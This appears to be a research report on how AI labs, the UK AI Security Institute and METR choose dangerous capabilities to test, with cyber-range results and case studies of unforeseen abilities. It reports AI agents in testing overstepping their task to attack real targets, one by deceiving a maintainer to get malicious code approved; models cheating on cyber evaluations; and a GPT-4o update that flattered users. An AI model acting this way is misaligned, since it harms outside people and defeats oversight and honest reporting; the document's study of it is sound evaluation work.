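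Google did not mention the study in its change log or short announcement for version 3.1. It did add a one-paragraph section on governance, where Google DeepMind had scored only 12%, but the section doesn't name who can block a release.

The study also scored all twelve companies between 0% and 10% on their plans to discover new kinds of danger. In version 3.1, Google promises to keep considering whether other domains could produce serious harm, and it can add them when it reviews the framework, at least once a year. It has not published who looks for new domains between reviews, or what evidence would justify adding one.

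## How outside evaluators choose: the UK AI Security Institute and METR

Outside evaluators have to wait for a developer to give them access to a model, while the developer can test it during training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, tests leading models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. It therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and it pays its staff less than they do.

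Outside evaluators often have access to a model for only a week or two, so they have to decide months ahead what to look for. AISI researches several dangers separately. METR, the nonprofit that compared developers' safety frameworks, is best known for one broad measure, the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete.

### AISI's six domains

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, divides the institute's work on risk into six domains:

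| Domain | Concern |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People using AI to attack computer systems |
| Dual-use science | Misuse of scientific abilities that also have beneficial uses |
| Criminal misuse | AI help with a range of crimes |
| Autonomous systems | AI systems that escape control or cause harm without meaningful human oversight |
| Societal resilience | Effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society |
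| Human influence | AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people |

When setting priorities, the institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government-backed research body is the right organisation to work on solutions. The first two criteria resemble OpenAI's severity and net-new tests, but the third has no equivalent among OpenAI's five tests.

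These factors don't require a good test or a mature threat model before AISI takes on a danger. That helps explain why AISI's list includes human influence, which OpenAI removed from its framework, and why AISI built the replication benchmark RepliBench while OpenAI was giving replication a lower status. OpenAI's reason was that the threat models were immature. In early 2026, AISI gave almost the same reason for hiring a new team, writing in its job advertisement that risk models for AI agents were "far less developed" than those for cyber, chemical and biological risks.

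Both decisions can be right. A developer that tracks a capability may have to delay a product when a test result is unclear. AISI advises governments and developers but does not decide on releases, so if it studies a danger that turns out to be minor, it mainly loses researchers' time.

Time to build tests is still scarce. In November 2024, the AI Security Institute wrote that its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours to build. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. By May 2025, the institute listed criminal misuse and human influence under their own headings. It promised to keep scanning for new risks with help from across government, society and the national security community. It named child sexual abuse material as an area it was exploring, and published its approach in December 2025.

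Outsiders can't check most of these choices. The institute withholds some of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and its agenda gives no details of the work on dual-use science. A government body has better reasons for secrecy than a company, but the secrecy leaves the same gap that Stelling and colleagues found in developers' frameworks, because readers can't see what the institute considered and left off the list.

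The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has to choose which models to test. In its first year, it focused on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general abilities. That saves effort, but a weaker model can matter more if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the smaller gap held, downloadable models would match the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026 between August and November.

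### Cyber tests since 2023

AISI begins its cyber work with scenarios of serious harm, which it develops with the National Cyber Security Centre and other government experts. It works out which abilities a model would need in each scenario and how much expertise an attacker would need to elicit them. It then builds tests of increasing difficulty, and by May 2025 it had more than 80 automated ones. Because these often failed to show the upper limit of a model's ability, AISI also had teams of cyber and AI specialists work with each model directly.

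The first tests, in 2023, were conversations in which testers questioned a chatbot. Capture-the-flag challenges came next, and then cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. The results show how quickly each kind of test became easy:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level tasks | Just over 10% solved on average, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
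| Expert-level capture-the-flag | No model could solve any before April 2025 | Mythos Preview solved 73%, April 2026 |
| The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps | Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 attempts, April 2026 |
| Zero Energy, a range with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, December 2026 |

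AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains the apprentice-level figures. The institute found improvement in every domain it tested, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. But models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK. Four months later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

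The institute's habit of recording partial progress had given it some early warning, since Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack.

AISI was monitoring the right ability but had expected it to grow more slowly. In May 2026, the institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models exceeded the earlier trends.

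The scores also need careful reading. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. The tests did not penalize it for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers there, so the failure provides almost no evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

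The institute responded by building harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The developers' safeguards were off, so a member of the public would not get the same help. Even so, a model solved the institute's hardest test less than eight months after the institute began building ranges harder than The Last Ones.

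Monitoring an ability closely therefore takes a lot of staff time for as long as the ability keeps improving. The cyber team has to build harder tests every few months, and the staff who build them can't spend those hours on crime or persuasion.

### The testing incident and the pause

The cyber work also put people outside the institute at risk. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. AI agents meant to attack a simulated network had instead taken action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get malicious code approved for a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour and has found no resulting harm.

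The agents acted outside their task in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters off. Some instructions contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to see what a capable attacker could achieve with them. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. Google and Anthropic face the same problem in deciding when to retest a model. When a team decides whether a model has changed enough to need new tests, it should also ask whether the old tests are still safe to run.

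AISI studies hacking, autonomy and human influence as separate domains. In this incident, an agent used all three abilities together because each helped it finish a hacking task. Studying them separately makes it easier to assign work to specialists, but somebody also has to test the combinations.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that several AISI teams worked on the repairs with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The teams tightened control of internet access, began monitoring each evaluation as it runs, and reconsidered how they design the tests. On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

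For about two months, AISI could not fully run the tests for the most dangerous hacking abilities, though it kept some tests going and moved people from other work to fix the problem. During those weeks, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 28 September, AISI published a new evaluation, run in simulation, which found that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned an unexpected behaviour into a repeatable test within two months. It also announced plans to work with METR on an independent review of the incident.

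In October, the institute set out the practices it thought developers most urgently needed. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) starts by observing that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. According to Xinhua's *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), the institute explained that safety evaluation had mostly focused on public release, but that a model with strong hacking skills can cause harm during training, internal use or testing. AISI wants to develop better practices with the industry rather than impose requirements.

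That priority is awkward for the institute, whose influence comes mainly from access to models before release. If the danger starts during training, a week of testing before launch is too late, and the institute can test earlier only if developers allow it.

### What the American centre works on

The institute's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously called CAISI. Its priorities are visible mainly in its projects. In July 2026 it joined AISI in assessing the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models. It has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

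The White House has also prioritised testing for hacking. In August it finalised voluntary tests of the hacking ability of the most advanced American models, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, though President Trump had started the work on the tests in June.

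Outsiders may find it harder to follow these choices in future. The Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Without published results, nobody outside government can tell whether the centre stopped monitoring a danger or found it and didn't disclose it.

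### METR's time horizon

A portfolio covers only the dangers that somebody has put in it. METR tries to track something more general. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

To estimate it, they assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks, using more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. They then had each model try the tasks and fitted a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The curve has this form:

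p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

In March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two and a quarter hours. In January 2026, METR revised its method, expanding the suite to 228 tasks, and estimated that horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the following month, was about 14.5 hours.

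Kwa and colleagues preferred this measure to existing benchmarks partly because benchmarks quickly become too easy. A test that is hard for this year's model is useless for comparing it with one from five years ago, but both can be measured in hours of human work. Benchmark designers also often choose tasks because current models fail at them, which distorts comparisons with people.

A general measure also lets METR rule out several dangers with one set of results. When it assessed GPT-5, METR considered whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself and survive in the outside world, or sabotage its developer. All three require the ability to complete long, complicated projects, which METR tests directly, so it could argue that a model with a horizon of about two hours was unlikely to manage them.

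Measuring time horizons may help most with dangers nobody has listed. A rising time horizon would not have revealed Mythos Preview's hacking skill specifically, but it would have indicated that the model could complete much longer technical projects of many kinds.

The same generality makes the measure less useful for choosing safeguards. A developer that learns that a model's time horizon has doubled still doesn't know whether to filter questions about biology or tighten its network security. The measure can also miss specialised systems. A model trained only on biological sequences might help design a dangerous pathogen but be unable to attempt any of METR's tasks.

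Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Most are self-contained, with a clear goal that a computer can check. METR tested this in 2025 by giving 18 tasks from real open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the automated tests about 38% of the time, but METR judged none of it ready to use without more work. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. When Kwa and colleagues looked at problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A horizon of ten hours for a newcomer might therefore be two hours or less for a maintainer.

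A 50% success rate seems too low for anyone relying on a model's work. With b at 1, a model with a 14.5-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. For monitoring danger, though, a 50% threshold may be too strict, because an attacker can often try again. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts would be enough for many criminals.

In 2026, AISI showed that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes the agent's measured ability and even how fast the leading models appear to improve. That July, it also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. An evaluator who misses the cheating will credit the model with work it did not do.

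METR's most serious practical problem is a shortage of long tasks. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours, a sixteenfold range that covers more than 17 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. If the trend continued for ten months after February 2026, the horizon would reach about 73 hours, or nearly two working weeks. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that long would take almost 11,000 hours, more than four times the human work behind the original study. METR doesn't need a separate set of tests for each danger, but its single set requires more and more work as the tasks get longer.

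AISI's cyber team has used a similar approach in one domain, measuring the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. This keeps the common scale and identifies the danger, but each domain needs a new set of timed tasks.

### What experts rank highest

Neither organisation's strategy settles where additional researchers or funding should go. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) put a version of that question to specialists in *Expert Survey*. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked the specialists to rate the ones they knew.

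Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average scores gave a figure called promise, with a maximum of 25. Of the 515 researchers invited between December 2024 and February 2025, 53 took part.

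| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge and grow with scale | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
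| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the ten highest-ranked areas were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities. The top area was forecasting which capabilities will appear. O'Brien and colleagues also singled out work on detecting capabilities that nobody has measured before. These answers support using both strategies, specific tests for known dangers and broader research that might reveal new ones.

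The exact order deserves little weight. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen to 19.13 and tied for fourth place. Most of those invited had written leading papers in the areas on the list, and they chose which areas to rate. People are unlikely to become experts in a subject they think is a waste of time, which pushes the scores up.

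The researchers also left out of the ranking any area with two or fewer ratings on either question. That was statistically reasonable, but it removes the areas with the fewest specialists, and a new danger will usually have few specialists at first.

The tractability question is the more useful contribution, because none of OpenAI's five criteria covers how much extra money or time would achieve. A team that already has 80 cyber tests may learn less from the 81st than from its first serious study of a neglected risk, even if hacking is the greater danger. But a low tractability score is a poor reason to give up on a subject. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but too hard to make progress on with $10 million over two years, including parts of computer security and the study of how models work internally. Those areas probably need more money and more time.

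## Surprises between 2020 and 2025: abilities nobody measured and progress forecasters underestimated

The specialists who ranked forecasting new abilities first had good reason to do so. At least four times between 2020 and 2025, AI models surprised people who followed them closely. Researchers found that existing models could solve far more problems than earlier tests had suggested. Users found that a chatbot could work out where they had taken a photo. An update made ChatGPT flatter people. Models mastered competition mathematics years before forecasters expected. Developers and forecasters have published enough about these episodes to show what they were measuring at the time and what they could have checked with little effort.

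### Step-by-step reasoning

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers usually tested such models by asking a question and reading the model's immediate answer, sometimes after showing it a few solved examples. The models did badly on arithmetic problems with several steps, and larger models did little better than smaller ones, so they seemed to lack the ability to solve them.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight problems with step-by-step solutions in the prompt before asking a new question. Google's PaLM model then solved 57% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers.

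A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same gain without any examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then fed the question and the reasoning back to the model and asked for the final answer. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already released, and tested it on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems:

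| What the model received | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with the working shown | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The original GPT-3 improved as well, so the ability had gone largely unnoticed for most of two years. Reynolds and McDonell had come close to finding it in 2021, when they published a prompt that told a model to solve a problem by splitting it into steps, but they did not measure its effect across a range of tasks. When Kojima and colleagues tried that prompt on MultiArith, it scored 72.2%.

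Twenty questions would have been enough to notice an effect this large. At these success rates, text-davinci-002 would answer about four correctly without the extra sentence and about 16 with it. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. The hard part was thinking of the right sentence, since others scored lower. "Let's think" scored only 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no instruction.

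A team could also have run the right check and missed the effect. Step-by-step prompting did not help small models, so testers who tried it on one to save money would have found nothing. It also lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some comparisons also depended on how the researchers asked for the final answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% on StrategyQA, a test of everyday reasoning, when they asked one way and 54.3% when they asked another.

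Better school arithmetic was not dangerous. But any test for dangerous abilities that required several steps of reasoning would probably have underestimated GPT-3 for the same reason, and testers would have had no sign of the error.

### Finding the place in a photograph

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. By the next day, people were posting examples of a new pastime, asking o3 to identify where a photo was taken. ForkLog describes users giving it restaurant menus, street scenes, building fronts and selfies.

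Anyone with a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription could test whether o3 could work out where a photo was taken. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) took a photo without obvious landmarks, uploaded it and typed "Guess where this photo was taken". He first turned off ChatGPT's memory because it otherwise used details from his earlier conversations.

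In a later post, Willison (2025) described a more careful trial by Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from images. o3 narrowly beat him over five rounds. Its guess was closer in only two, but by enough to give it the higher total score. Patterson also put false coordinates in some of the image files. o3 detected a mismatch between one set, which pointed to suburban Bangkok, and the picture, which showed the Andes, so it was not simply reading location data from the file.

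The o3 model could not always tell where a photo was taken. When a reporter tested it for TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT*, it spent several minutes on one picture without reaching an answer. For a portrait with a blurred background, it could only narrow the location to Midtown Manhattan.

OpenAI knew that ChatGPT could guess where a photo was taken before the public did. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* traces the craze to an example in OpenAI's announcement of the two models. *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025) says the ability had "been around for a while".

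OpenAI had also tested an earlier model's ability to work out where a photo was taken. Its September 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, describes tests of whether the model could name the city in a photo. The card warns that people could use the ability to find someone who did not want to be found, but adds that the model usually could not narrow a location down further than the city. The system card for o3 and o4-mini reports no comparable test. OpenAI may have run one privately, but outsiders had no updated figure when the new models came out.

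Employees could easily have produced a new figure by contributing 50 photos from their own phones, removing the location data and measuring how far each model's guess was from where the photo was taken. Five rounds of GeoGuessr are enough to show that a model is roughly as good as a skilled player, but a privacy team would want to know how often the model can find a street or a house.

OpenAI would not have tracked the ability even after a worrying result, because a stalker finding one person's home falls far short of the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. That limit is reasonable for a framework about catastrophes if another team checks for smaller harms and repeats its tests when the models improve.

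### The update that flattered people

Nine days after releasing o3, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update changed the model's behaviour without giving it a new skill.

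The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

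OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it, and then making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

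Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. Now suppose three changes each add ten percentage points to the weight of user approval. Any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66. All three together put the flattering answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

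OpenAI tested the combined update with automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checks for harmful answers, and conversations between experienced staff and the model. It also ran A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product among a small group of users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet produced a test that an update had to pass.

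Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were not specifically looking for sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The automated results generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI launched it despite the testers' vague concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The favourable numbers deserved less weight than they got. The A/B tests measured user approval partly through thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that learns to win approval by flattering people will do well on such tests. The testers' impressions were less precise but provided separate evidence.

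OpenAI could have followed up the testers' unease with a short, targeted test. For example, staff could have shown the old and new versions 50 weak business plans, presenting each plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the new version praised the user's own plans much more than the old version did, the testers would have had a measurement to weigh against the A/B results. Anthropic researchers had published similar tests in 2023.

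The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. Letting every uneasy tester stop a launch would delay many harmless updates, so it seems better to respond to a tester's worry with a day of targeted testing and to stop the launch if that testing finds a problem.

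OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A team that looks only at changes in the model would miss this shift, which matters because the same flattery does more harm to someone in distress than to someone fixing a spreadsheet.

### Mathematics, watched and misjudged

AI progress in mathematics was already being measured, but forecasters underestimated it. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley, which had created a set of competition problems called MATH, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on it. The best score at that time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% for 30 June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

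The forecasters had not expected a score slightly above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too high. He had also paid a separate group with a strong record about $2,500 to forecast the score for 2026. The 2022 result was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a one in four chance of a higher score in 2026.

The apparent size of the forecasting error depends on timing. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecast fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. This single result covered several years of expected progress, and a dangerous capability could similarly emerge undetected between two scheduled tests.

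The forecasters' underestimates were partly excusable, because the contest's software limited how much uncertainty they could express on some questions and they had seen few attempts at MATH. One reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that models had not used step-by-step reasoning in the early results. The first surprise therefore contributed to this one, because forecasters were extrapolating from scores that understated what models could do.

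The same reader suggested a simple check of how scores on other benchmarks changed soon after their release. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One example proves little, but forecasters could have learned from a dozen how often a very low score rises quickly. They might still have considered 12.7% the most likely result, but with a much wider range.

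Progress stayed ahead of the original forecasts. The best score on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, and the forecasting site Metaculus settled the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in which 169 participants spent four months predicting events related to AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records across many subjects, and others were experts in particular fields. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for secondary school students. The median date was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among AI experts.

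Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, one short of gold, and 35 in July 2025, enough for gold, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) reports claims of gold-level scores for several AI systems that year. About half of these systems wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and the others worked in ordinary language.

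The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given such an early gold medal a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on MATH and on two tests of knowledge and reading. These four misses are better described as one large error about the pace of AI, since faster general progress would raise all the scores together. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500.

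The forecasters overestimated progress in some other areas. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. In Steinhardt's contest, too, models improved more slowly than forecast at recognising images altered to fool them. A safety team that doubled every forecast because of the mathematics results would therefore make some forecasts worse.

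Part of the superforecasters' error was avoidable. In their first round, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, though Google's model had already reached 50.3% or was about to. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) attributes this to their failure to anticipate Google's result, and suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it in time. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, quotes one tournament team's warning that most members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

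*Calabi-Yau at 50* recalls that in 2020 the researcher Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. His colleagues took it as a joke because he was extrapolating from chess and Go alone. The prediction now looks conservative, since by late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### Forecasts have improved more for benchmarks than for dangers

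A later survey gives a more encouraging picture of mathematics and a less encouraging one of hacking. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach by the end of 2025. Most of those who answered had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
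|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

During the survey, OpenAI announced much higher scores for its o3 model in mathematics and software, which helped people who answered late. The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. The largest error was on Cybench, which Claude Mythos Preview later solved completely. Some respondents had expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

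The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks they gave such a low chance mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. A safety team should not assume that forecasters who predict progress in mathematics well will be equally good at predicting how much a model helps an attacker. The Forecasting Research Institute now puts questions to a standing panel, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts of METR's time horizon, a measure closer to what evaluators use.

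### Whether abilities really appear suddenly

Safety teams can watch a dangerous ability develop if it grows gradually, but tests of smaller models may give no warning of one that appears abruptly in larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) argued that some abilities do appear this way. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some tests, scores stayed near chance over a long range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

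Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, a five-digit answer to a sum may count as correct only if every digit is right. Steady gains on each part can then look like a sudden jump, as with the ten-step attack described earlier.

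Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing every question on a 100-question test, so testers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

This explains many jumps well, but it should only partly reassure a safety team. An attacker needs a working exploit, and one that is 80% correct may be useless, so the harm can arrive suddenly even if the skills behind it grew smoothly. Teams also have to choose a gradual measure before the jump, which is much harder than finding a smooth curve afterwards because they may not yet know which component skills matter.

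Neither side's explanation fully covers the 2022 prompting results. Kojima and colleagues used the same scoring to plot two lines against model size, and got a mostly flat line with ordinary questions and a steep one when they prompted the models to reason step by step. The first line was flat because ordinary questions did not bring out an ability that the large models had.

Later research has had some success in predicting jumps in ability. In 2024, Charlie Snell and three colleagues found that giving small models extra training on a task made the jump appear at a smaller model size. By tracking how that size changed with the amount of extra training, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would acquire the ability. Anthropic once required a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, so such a prediction would have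 covered roughly one interval between its tests. But the method requires a test for the ability, so it cannot predict abilities nobody has thought of.

In July 2022, Steinhardt listed the improvements he expected to raise scores on the MATH benchmark over the following year, such as larger models and better step-by-step prompts, and estimated how much each would add. The actual score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, close to the middle. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data and had overlooked that some things could get worse. A safety team could forecast a dangerous ability the same way, by listing the changes planned for the next model and estimating how much each might increase that ability.

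### What kind of miss each one was

The four surprises do not divide neatly into unmeasured abilities, underestimates and unheeded warnings.

| Surprise | Who noticed | Time after release | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Researchers outside OpenAI | Nearly two years for the original GPT-3 | Underestimate, from poor elicitation |
| Locating photos | OpenAI, then users | Public within a day | Apparently unmeasured in the new models |
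| Flattery | Some testers, then users and OpenAI | Before release, then two to three days | Unmeasured behaviour and an unheeded warning |
| Mathematics | Forecasters and researchers | Does not apply | Underestimate of the pace |

Step-by-step reasoning could also count as unmeasured, since few people had tested models with prompts that elicit it. But researchers were already measuring arithmetic, so adding it to a list of abilities to watch would have changed nothing. They needed better elicitation. For photos, OpenAI already had a test and needed a rule for repeating it. For the flattering update, OpenAI needed both a sycophancy test and a way for a bad result to delay the launch.

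Some of these surprises were not misses by a strict definition, since nobody has shown that school arithmetic or Olympiad medals endangered anyone. They matter here because the same errors could lead safety teams to miss a dangerous ability.

### The misses that nobody counts

These four cases are on the list because they became famous, so they don't by themselves show that safety teams should have been watching more. Correct decisions to ignore an ability don't get post-mortems. Models can also write limericks, identify mushrooms, imitate regional accents in text and do thousands of other things that no safety team follows closely, and most of those abilities have caused no serious harm.

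In the earlier example, a team has 200 candidate abilities, four of them dangerous. If it watches 20, including three of the dangerous ones, it ignores 180 and is right about 179 of them. Anyone who later studies only the disasters will find the one mistake and may conclude that the team chose badly.

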